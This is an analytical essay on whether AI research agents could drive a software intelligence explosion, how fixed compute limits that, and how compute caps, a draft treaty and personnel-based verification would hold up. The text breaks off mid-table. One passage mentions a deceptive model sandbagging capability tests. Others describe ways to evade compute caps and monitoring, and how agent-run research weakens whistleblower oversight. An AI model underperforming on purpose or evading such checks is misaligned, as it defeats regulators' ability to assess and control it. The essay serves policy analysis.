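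Forethought replies that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could make the next run three times shorter and still use ten times more effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of the simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and the results barely changed. That version leaves out Ord's minimum, so it does not test what would happen if training stopped getting shorter. Developers can avoid the wait by fine-tuning models and improving scaffolding, but nobody knows how much these methods can improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

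## Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop the acceleration?

The feedback loop gives a company more and better research agents, but the agents still have to test their ideas, and the computing power for tests does not grow when the stock of chips is fixed. Tadepalli's model, in which an explosion occurred in 49% of random draws, leaves this problem out because its "compute" includes only the chips that run the agents. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to an explosion but does not find it decisive.

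### The case for a bottleneck

Developers can't reliably predict by reasoning alone whether a new optimizer or data filter will improve a large model, so they have to train a model to find out. A million agents could write the code for every test in an afternoon, but they would have to queue for the same chips. They could waste less compute by catching bugs before a run starts and canceling runs that are going badly. Once that waste was gone, more agents would add little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each discovery takes more tests than the last, and with a fixed number of tests a month, progress would slow down.

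Small tests help only up to a point, since many ideas that do well in them fail at scale. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's review of software progress, adds that the size of the final training run may be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of a decade's efficiency gains to two ideas that paid off more as training runs grew, and under a cap the runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme version of this:

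C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. While A is below T, C rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't raise C until the developer gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because the runs were getting larger. If the number of chips stopped growing, they might look for a different kind.

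### A formula with a ceiling

Economists use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K the compute for experiments and L the research labor, including the labor of AI systems. Each equals 1 at today's level. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the start, and ρ determines how easily the inputs replace each other. If ρ is above 0, they are substitutes, and enough labor makes up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits how much extra labor can speed up progress. If ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), in which extra labor always helps but with diminishing returns.

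If ρ is negative and labor (L) grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace of research (Y) approaches α^(1/ρ) × K, where K is compute and α is its weight. With equal weights (α = 0.5), ρ = −0.2 and K = 1, the pace can never exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, no matter how many researchers there are or how good they are.

The table shows the formula's results with equal weights and fixed compute. It also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which economists usually report.

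| ρ | σ | Pace with 2× labor | 100× labor | 10,000× labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41× | 10× | 100× | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41× | 7.7× | 36× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40× | 6.0× | 15× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38× | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

Researchers at Epoch AI made the argument using an elasticity of 0.7, which two economists had estimated for American manufacturing. That puts ρ near −0.4 and the ceiling at about six times the present pace. According to Forethought, estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

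The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which gets much less attention. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of research spending roughly indicates its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves about two-thirds for compute and related costs. With ρ at −0.2, setting α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, while setting it to 0.45, the value in Greenblatt's formula, raises the ceiling from 32 to 54.

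### Returns below 1 without any ceiling

Fixed compute can prevent an explosion even if ρ is exactly 0. An argument that has circulated on online forums starts from r, the returns to research, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. That condition assumes that doubling the number of agents doubles the research. If compute carries weight α and does not grow, doubling the agents multiplies research effort by only 2^(1 − α), and the condition becomes

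r × (1 − α) > 1

With α at two-thirds, r has to exceed 3 for the acceleration to continue. Most of the central estimates in the last section lie between 0.8 and 1.9. Only the estimate for SAT solvers, 3.5, is high enough.

Forethought's simulation cuts r by a similar factor, about 2.4, to account for fixed compute. Its median r stays above 1 only because Davidson and Houlden first raised the measured value to allow for better abilities and post-training. The two sides therefore disagree more about those upward adjustments, which rest on judgment, than about the penalty for fixed compute.

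### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, in AI research. They collected wages, headcounts, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee should then rise by σ percent, so regressing the log of compute per employee on the log of the ratio of wages to compute prices gives an estimate of σ.

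Their first version measures research compute in plain FLOP and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, which means they were treating compute and labor as substitutes.

The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs, by dividing research compute by training compute. Training runs grew faster than FLOP got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not easily replace them with labor and that the two inputs are complements. This version gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were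 zero, the two inputs would be perfect complements, and extra agents could not speed up research at all without extra experiments.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a useful test needs a fixed amount of computation or a fixed fraction of the current largest run. Whitfill and Wu note that if tests needed only a fixed amount, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it clearly did. That favors the fixed-fraction assumption, though they do not settle on either.

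The data are too weak to support firm conclusions anyway. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job postings and similar sources. They also set research compute at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but both could be badly wrong if it changed over the decade. The assumption also puts the same training compute figures on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit is partly an artifact.

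The robustness checks are less consistent than Whitfill and Wu suggest in calling the results qualitatively similar throughout. With a different method of calculating compute prices, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. In the formula above, that corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, too high to matter for years. Using only data from 2020 onward gives a σ of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with the inputs being either substitutes or complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

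### More experiments from the same chips

The strongest reply in Forethought's paper is that research needs experiments, and that the same chips can run more of them as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many tests with models of a given ability. The same chips may also run twice as many agents. In the formula, K and L then both grow in proportion to software efficiency, S. Doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever ρ is, so

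research effort ∝ S

This brings back the simple condition that r must exceed 1, and makes ρ irrelevant. The ceiling and the threefold cut in r both came from holding one input fixed.

The sceptics answer that tests have to scale with the models. A company that trains its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP may want to test each new idea at 1% of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company uses the gain to make its best model better, and each test still takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of useful tests therefore stays fixed, and compute limits progress again. This is the second version in Whitfill and Wu's paper.

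Forethought replies that if a shortage of large experiments held back software progress, progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet software progress has not visibly slowed. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues fit this, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. But this is weak evidence about the effect of a compute cap, because without one a single company could keep up its own number of large tests by spending more, as the leading ones did. And if much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few ideas, it would have continued even as large tests became scarce.

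The answer depends on how small a test can be and still predict what happens in a large run. If agents learn to extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run many more tests on the same chips. This one-time gain would raise the limit on how fast progress can go, but progress would keep accelerating only if the tests kept shrinking.

### Better-chosen experiments

Agents could also learn more from each test by choosing better tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same kind of problem, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, with a single H100 and at most 40 hours of chip time. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for all of them.

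The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best expert on each task to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For work like this, using the model is roughly equivalent to having chips 2.3 times as fast. This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final scores that models reach with the whole budget have improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. For a company under a compute cap, exceeding an expert's result on the same chips matters more than matching it with less compute.

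Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Everything ran on one chip, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can predict which small-scale successes will carry over to a large run.

A lack of ideas sometimes limits agents before a lack of compute does. METR (2026) gave several models continuous access to four H100 machines and asked them to speed up the NanoGPT training code. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the setup encouraged wasteful testing. The total gains were modest, and METR thinks a more economical setup would probably not have raised the best speedup. Compute is not the main constraint on agents like these, but it would start to limit progress when agents got better at research, which is also when the feedback loop would become strong.

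### How far to trust the formula

Forethought also questions the estimates of ρ. Economists estimated it in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise that ratio by a factor of thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust both a ceiling of 6 and the claim that there is no ceiling.

Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, possibly because firms need time to reorganize around a plentiful input. Fast agents might reorganize AI research in weeks. As a toy example, he imagines agents so numerous that they simulate experiments by thought alone, replacing compute entirely. This would not work under a fixed compute budget, because the agents themselves run on chips, and a model that works through a neural network's arithmetic step by step uses vastly more compute than running the network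 directly.

A better argument is that factory data cover only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one, and their median answer was six times. The survey is small and the answers are guesses, but they suggest that talent matters a lot at the current amount of compute.

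Davidson relies most on his sense of which ceilings are plausible. He has talked with AI researchers about what unlimited talent could do, such as optimizing every part of the system, and finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, but concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He thinks the choice of ρ within that range matters little while AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. But at 1,000 times, the formula gives a pace of 32 with ρ at 0 and 10 with ρ at −0.2, a threefold difference early on.

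A company might also improve its models in ways that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding or training data. Ho agrees that a compute shortage might not hold back improvements in data, for example if AI systems built better practice problems for other AI systems.

The two sides still give fairly close probabilities. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of something similar at about 15%.

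### Experiments that could settle it

The direct test is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and see how much each discovers. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials to measure the elasticity. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed an experiment that randomized both labor and compute among the things they hoped companies would do, and described it as expensive. No published study from 2026 appears to have run one. TasteVal comes closest, but it gave everyone the same budget.

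*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, found that runs using more of their compute budget scored higher. The rank correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs, with the agent and model held fixed. More compute may improve results, or agents may keep going when their search is going well. Randomizing how much compute each run gets would help distinguish these explanations.

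Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions of the trial. A company could use AI agents in place of human staff, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers can't guess precisely enough for the survey to distinguish a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.4. In the table above, doubling labor multiplies the predicted pace by 1.41 in the first case and 1.38 in the second. The predictions differ clearly only when the ratio of labor to compute changes enormously. With a hundredfold change, they are 10 and 3.9. Nobody can hire a hundred times as many human researchers for a trial, but a company could run a hundred times as many agents or give some teams a hundredth of the usual compute.

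Such a trial should also vary the size of the tests. Teams could develop ideas at several small scales, and the company could then try them all in a large run to see how often the small results held up. This would provide direct evidence on the dispute over near-frontier experiments, though only a few companies and governments have enough chips to do it.

### What this means for a cap on chips

Suppose a treaty cuts a company's chips, and with them its agents and experiments, by 90%. If efficient software can make up for both losses, the company must make its software ten times more efficient to return to its old pace of research. At Forethought's estimated rate of a doubling every six months, that would take about 20 months, or longer if the cut also slowed the search for improvements. The cap would then delay the acceleration, which could resume on the remaining chips.

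If nothing can substitute for large tests, better software can restore the number of agents running under a cap, but not the number of large tests. The maximum pace of research then falls in proportion to the number of chips and stays there as long as the cap holds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its forecasts on a version of this view, in which compute is the main constraint on progress and extra labor does not help. Its model explicitly rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, so its forecasts are not evidence that a cap would prevent one.

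AI research could speed up considerably even if compute is a binding bottleneck. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, a company that kept all its present chips could make progress more than five times as fast as today before the shortage of compute held it back. Some improvements also need little compute at any stage. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that certain changes to a model's design help even at very small scales, and concluded that progress on them could continue under hardware controls. Freezing the number of chips would therefore not hold AI research to its present speed. A government that wanted to do so would have to reduce the number of chips or also restrict the research.

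## What do compute caps still limit when software keeps improving?

A compute cap can limit any of three quantities. A per-run cap limits the FLOP a developer may use to train one model. A cumulative cap limits the total FLOP a developer may use over a period, such as a year, for any purpose. An installed-stock cap limits the number of chips a developer or country may hold.

An H100 running at 30% of its top speed performs just under 10²² FLOP a year. At that rate, a company limited to 1,000 H100s can use at most about 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A cap on chips therefore also limits total FLOP and the size of any training run, but a cap on the size of training runs does not limit chips or total FLOP. A company with a million H100s could do about 10,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every year without breaking a per-run cap of that size.

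Barnett notes that researchers can adapt to either of the broader caps by using a fixed allowance of FLOP more efficiently or running a fixed set of chips for longer. More importantly, all three caps count physical operations, and none limits what a developer gets out of each operation.

### Ways around a per-run cap

The easiest way around a per-run cap is to split the run. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) points out that developers often publish partly trained models, which other developers then train further. Nobody tracks the total compute used across these stages. Developers can also train several specialized models and combine them afterward, and it is unclear whose FLOP should count.

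A developer can also spread a large run across many small clusters in different places, which makes it harder to detect but doesn't reduce the FLOP it uses. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists possible responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent violator might disguise those transfers.

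Post-training can also make a model much more capable with little compute. Heim and Koessler did not expect its gains to match those from several generations of larger training runs, but they wrote before reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, made post-training much more important.

Distillation is especially useful under a cap because models trained before the cap can serve as teachers. A developer that is no longer allowed to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP can still train a small one on the outputs of an older model trained with that much compute.

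A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as one above it. Longer inference stops helping at some point, so a model of GPT-4's quality might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Getting past that point takes a lot of work by researchers, though research agents could do some of it. Counting inference toward the threshold is awkward, because whether a model exceeded it would then depend on how people used the model.

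A cumulative cap covers all of these methods if it counts every operation, but it would be much harder to administer because a regulator would have to meter everything a company's chips do.

### More agents on the same chips

Suppose a company under an installed-stock cap has enough chips to run 10,000 research agents. If better software makes inference three times as efficient, the same chips can run 30,000 agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve the efficiency of inference about threefold each year, after setting aside cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. After three years at that rate, the company could run 270,000 agents. It would still hold the same chips and use the same total FLOP, so if it did no large training runs, it would comply with all three caps.

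The company would probably have to train some new models to lower its inference costs, since much of the fall in these costs comes from distilling large models into small ones. A very low cap on compute per training run could prevent that. The additional agents would also share the same compute for experiments, which could slow their research.

### A draft treaty with compute limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI much smarter than people. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to impose such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries and would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with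 a veto. A technical body would run the monitoring. Developers could keep running existing models.

| Quantity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted by size |
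| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The treaty therefore limits both the compute used in each run and the size of unmonitored clusters. The Executive Council could limit how many chips the world makes each year, but the treaty does not fix the total number.

The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. The separate limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications. However, the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to each run separately, and the definitions have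 no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of runs, but only if each run exceeded 10²² FLOP.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These estimates assume low-precision arithmetic and half of top speed, which is optimistic for the person training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, although a data center with 100,000 is easy to find.

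### The same limits three years later

Suppose that software progress continues after the treaty takes effect and multiplies training efficiency by *g* every year. After *t* years, a permitted run is worth

10²⁴ × g^t FLOP at the starting efficiency

To keep unmonitored clusters as weak as they were at the start, governments would have to lower the limit to 16 / g^t chips.

Scher and colleagues take *g*, the yearly gain in efficiency, to be 3, so the gain after three years is 27. The largest legal run would then be equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the starting efficiency, nearly three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To offset this gain, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, roughly one or two high-end gaming cards. If the limit stayed at 16, an unmonitored cluster could match the original 10²⁴-FLOP run in 27 days instead of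 two years.

| Yearly gain | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after 1 year | Chip limit after 1 year | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after 3 years | Chip limit after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 9× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.02 |
| 60× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.00007 |

The 9× row shows what would happen if research agents doubled the pace of software progress, so that two years of 3× gains happened in one. METR estimated about a doubling for Anthropic, though its estimate covers progress from hardware as well as software. The row is also close to Ho's best guess of 10×, so it may describe the current pace.

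The lowest rate comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which holds data and model size fixed. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. That rate measures how quickly developers match an ability somebody has already demonstrated, which is easier than reaching a new one. It still matters for the treaty, because small permitted runs would be catching up with stronger models from before the ban. Three years at 60× would be a gain of more than 200,000-fold, which is hard to believe under anything like current conditions.

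A software intelligence explosion could produce gains on that scale within a year. A chip slower than the graphics processor in an ordinary phone would then be able to do work that took 16 H100s before those gains.

If the most important innovations help less at small scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, these figures probably overstate what small clusters would gain. Nobody has measured how much less a cluster of 16 chips would gain.

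### Less time to respond to a violation

A country that honors a cap needs enough time to react if a rival secretly breaks it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this time shrinks during a pause. The leading country stops improving its models, while a rival six months behind secretly continues, using its own research and whatever it can learn from the leader. A rival that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries' chip stocks keep doubling every six months, a rival that starts two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months.

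As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and a hypothetical scenario, so the mechanism is more informative than the exact durations.

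An installed-stock cap would remove the cause of the shrinkage in Gan's model by stopping the growth in chips. But Forethought estimates that software progress doubles effective compute every six months, the same rate at which Gan assumes both countries' compute grows as they add chips. A secret project whose software improved at that rate would gain effective compute just as fast on a frozen stock of chips.

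### Hooker's criticism and Heim and Koessler's defense

Hooker argues that training compute is a poor measure of risk to begin with. The EU and the US government gave no scientific reason for setting their thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Two models can use the same FLOP even though only one has had safety training. Developers may also try to evade a threshold. Biden's executive order set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could have avoided by keeping such data below half of the total.

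She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute does not matter, because many of the comparisons are between newer and older models. A developer with the newer methods and more compute would usually have done better still.

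Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. As a first filter, a threshold only has to ensure that regulators know about a model and that its developer spends enough on understanding the risks. The safety measures required should then depend on tests of the model. The EU's law works roughly this way, and a company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

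Training compute is a less direct measure of risk than tests of a model's abilities, but it is much harder to fake. Companies can choose flattering tests, and a company or a deceptive model can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically, the way the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would guarantee them a manageable number of models and cover models already in use. But such a threshold cannot work as a cap, because the top 10% of models could become far more dangerous every year while the percentage stayed the same.

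Both sides were arguing about thresholds that trigger scrutiny. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP relies more heavily on the same crude measure, and Heim and Koessler's defense does not cover it, since they say compute generally should not determine the final restrictions. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

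### Thresholds in force in 2026

The EU's compute threshold is still a filter, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler advised against counting because they considered it impractical. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and developers of covered models must report serious safety incidents. Like the EU's law, it does not limit the size of training runs.

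*Article 51* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, through a delegated act (a type of secondary legislation), to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission has been slow to do so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

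It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering the same abilities, but also a reason to raise it, because they let startups and academics train models that the rules were never meant for. Cheaper hardware also brings in more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. If the EU leaves its threshold alone, regulators will have to examine many more models each year, while equally capable models trained with less compute fall outside the presumption.

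### Lowering a cap on a schedule

A treaty could lower its caps every year to match expected software progress. If software improved by 3× a year, the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² in just over four years, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would fall below a single H100 after two and a half years. At 9× a year, both would take about half as long.

The limit on clusters would therefore fail well before the cap on training runs. Inspectors in a declared data center can check whether a run exceeds 10²³ FLOP about as easily as whether it exceeds 10²⁴. They cannot search every home and office for a gaming card, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments must either monitor more compute as efficiency improves or monitor a large amount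 from the start.

Each tenfold reduction in the initial cap adds about two years if software improves 3× a year, one year at 10× and seven months at 60×. But a schedule written in advance has to assume a rate, and published estimates range from 1.6× to 60×. Automated research makes choosing a rate harder because the rate could jump partway through the schedule.

Heim and Koessler note that the threshold may not have to fall as fast as software improves, since society may learn to cope with models of a given ability. That is reasonable for risks such as fraud or routine hacking, but it does little to address the main fear of Scher and colleagues, which is a system that people could not control at all.

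### Tying a cap to measured abilities

Governments could instead lower a cap whenever models trained just below it reach a given level of ability, which avoids having to guess the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues include a version of this. Inspectors would see training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the technical body would test the resulting models. If models trained with the same compute kept improving, the technical body would know that software progress was eroding the limits.

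The draft also lets the technical body's director-general lower the FLOP or cluster limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore veto a permanent reduction, and the country that expected to gain more from the higher limit would be more tempted to do so.

Testing also detects only the improvements that developers use in monitored runs. A company that secretly found a better method could leave it out, and a covert project would not submit its models at all. The treaty's list of approved techniques makes this problem worse in one respect, because if every monitored run uses old methods, test results will stay steady even while someone outside the system makes rapid progress. The tests also come after training, so any correction is late. That might not matter much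 with a gradual gain of 3× a year, but a single innovation on the scale of the transformer would bring two years of gains at once.

### Adding limits on research

The third remedy is to slow the software progress that erodes the cap. Scher and colleagues' draft bans research that would advance general AI abilities or undermine verification. If the ban cut the yearly software gain from 3× to 1.2×, a permitted run would be equivalent to only 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, and a limit of 9 chips would keep unmonitored clusters as weak as they were at the start. The limits could then last for many years with occasional adjustments.

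A narrower alternative is to restrict only research that takes a lot of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests slowing the growth of effective compute through rules on making and acquiring chips, and perhaps on compute-intensive algorithmic experiments. The aim is to buy time, because the paper describes an indefinite ban at a fixed number of FLOP or a fixed level of ability as probably unworkable. Rules on large experiments would be easier to enforce than rules on ideas, because large experiments need many chips. But such rules would miss the half of Barnett's 36 innovations that researchers could have developed on eight H100s.

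Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but that limits aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a capable research agent could fit on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor. Nobody could be sure such a model had been deleted, because its parameters take up about a terabyte and there is no reliable way to verify that every copy is gone. He therefore wants governments to be able to stop training before such a model exists.

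## Why does monitoring human researchers weaken when AI systems do the research?

A ban on AI research works only if governments can tell when somebody breaks it. While people do the research, the cheapest way to find out is to watch and question them.

### Checks that rely on people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three checks of this kind, which it calls personnel-based verification. Whistleblower programs give employees a protected way to report violations. Inspectors interview employees and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies recruit informants and intercept messages. All three rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group.

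None of these checks needs new technology, so governments could start quickly. They also protect the technical checks, because a state would need engineers to tamper with the monitoring equipment on its chips, and any of those engineers could report it.

Authorities could begin with a list of names. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the publications for six leading models, and estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, allowing for companies that publish no figures. They think only hundreds of these people are critical. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to build a leading model. A wider list could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge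 of AI, which is far too many to watch.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have each country set up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research, meaning research that the treaty bans or allows only under monitoring. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do such research, and the interviewee's home government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, is a precedent for this. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers too, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects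 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question any employee of a facility and examine any records they consider relevant. Representatives of the inspected country attend the interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant. The head of the inspection team can then put the question to the government in writing, and the inspectors may note any refusal in their report. These rules help inspectors check what people tell them against the records, but an employee is unlikely to confess in front of officials from their own government. This is one reason to give employees a separate, confidential channel.

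### What changes when agents do the work

Personnel-based verification rests on the assumptions that research skill is scarce, that projects need many people, that people talk about their work, and that new researchers take years to train. Research agents weaken all four assumptions.

Monitors can keep a short list of suspects because few people have the skills to do the research, but anyone with a model's parameters can run many equally skilled copies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, six times the estimated technical staff of all the top companies combined. Most of these agents are much worse than the staff at judging which ideas matter, so the best researchers are still scarce, but agents already do much of the other work.

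The scarcity of skilled researchers also makes legal penalties more effective. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. This speculative estimate applies to human effort. If agents can do the research, a few people willing to break the law could replace thousands who are not.

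The number of people matters because each of them might report the project. If each of n insiders has an independent probability p of reporting it in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a made-up p of 0.5%. The first three rows use counts from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* of the contributors that companies listed for real models. The last two rows describe hypothetical projects in which agents do most of the work.

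| Project | Insiders | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1,254 | 99.8% |
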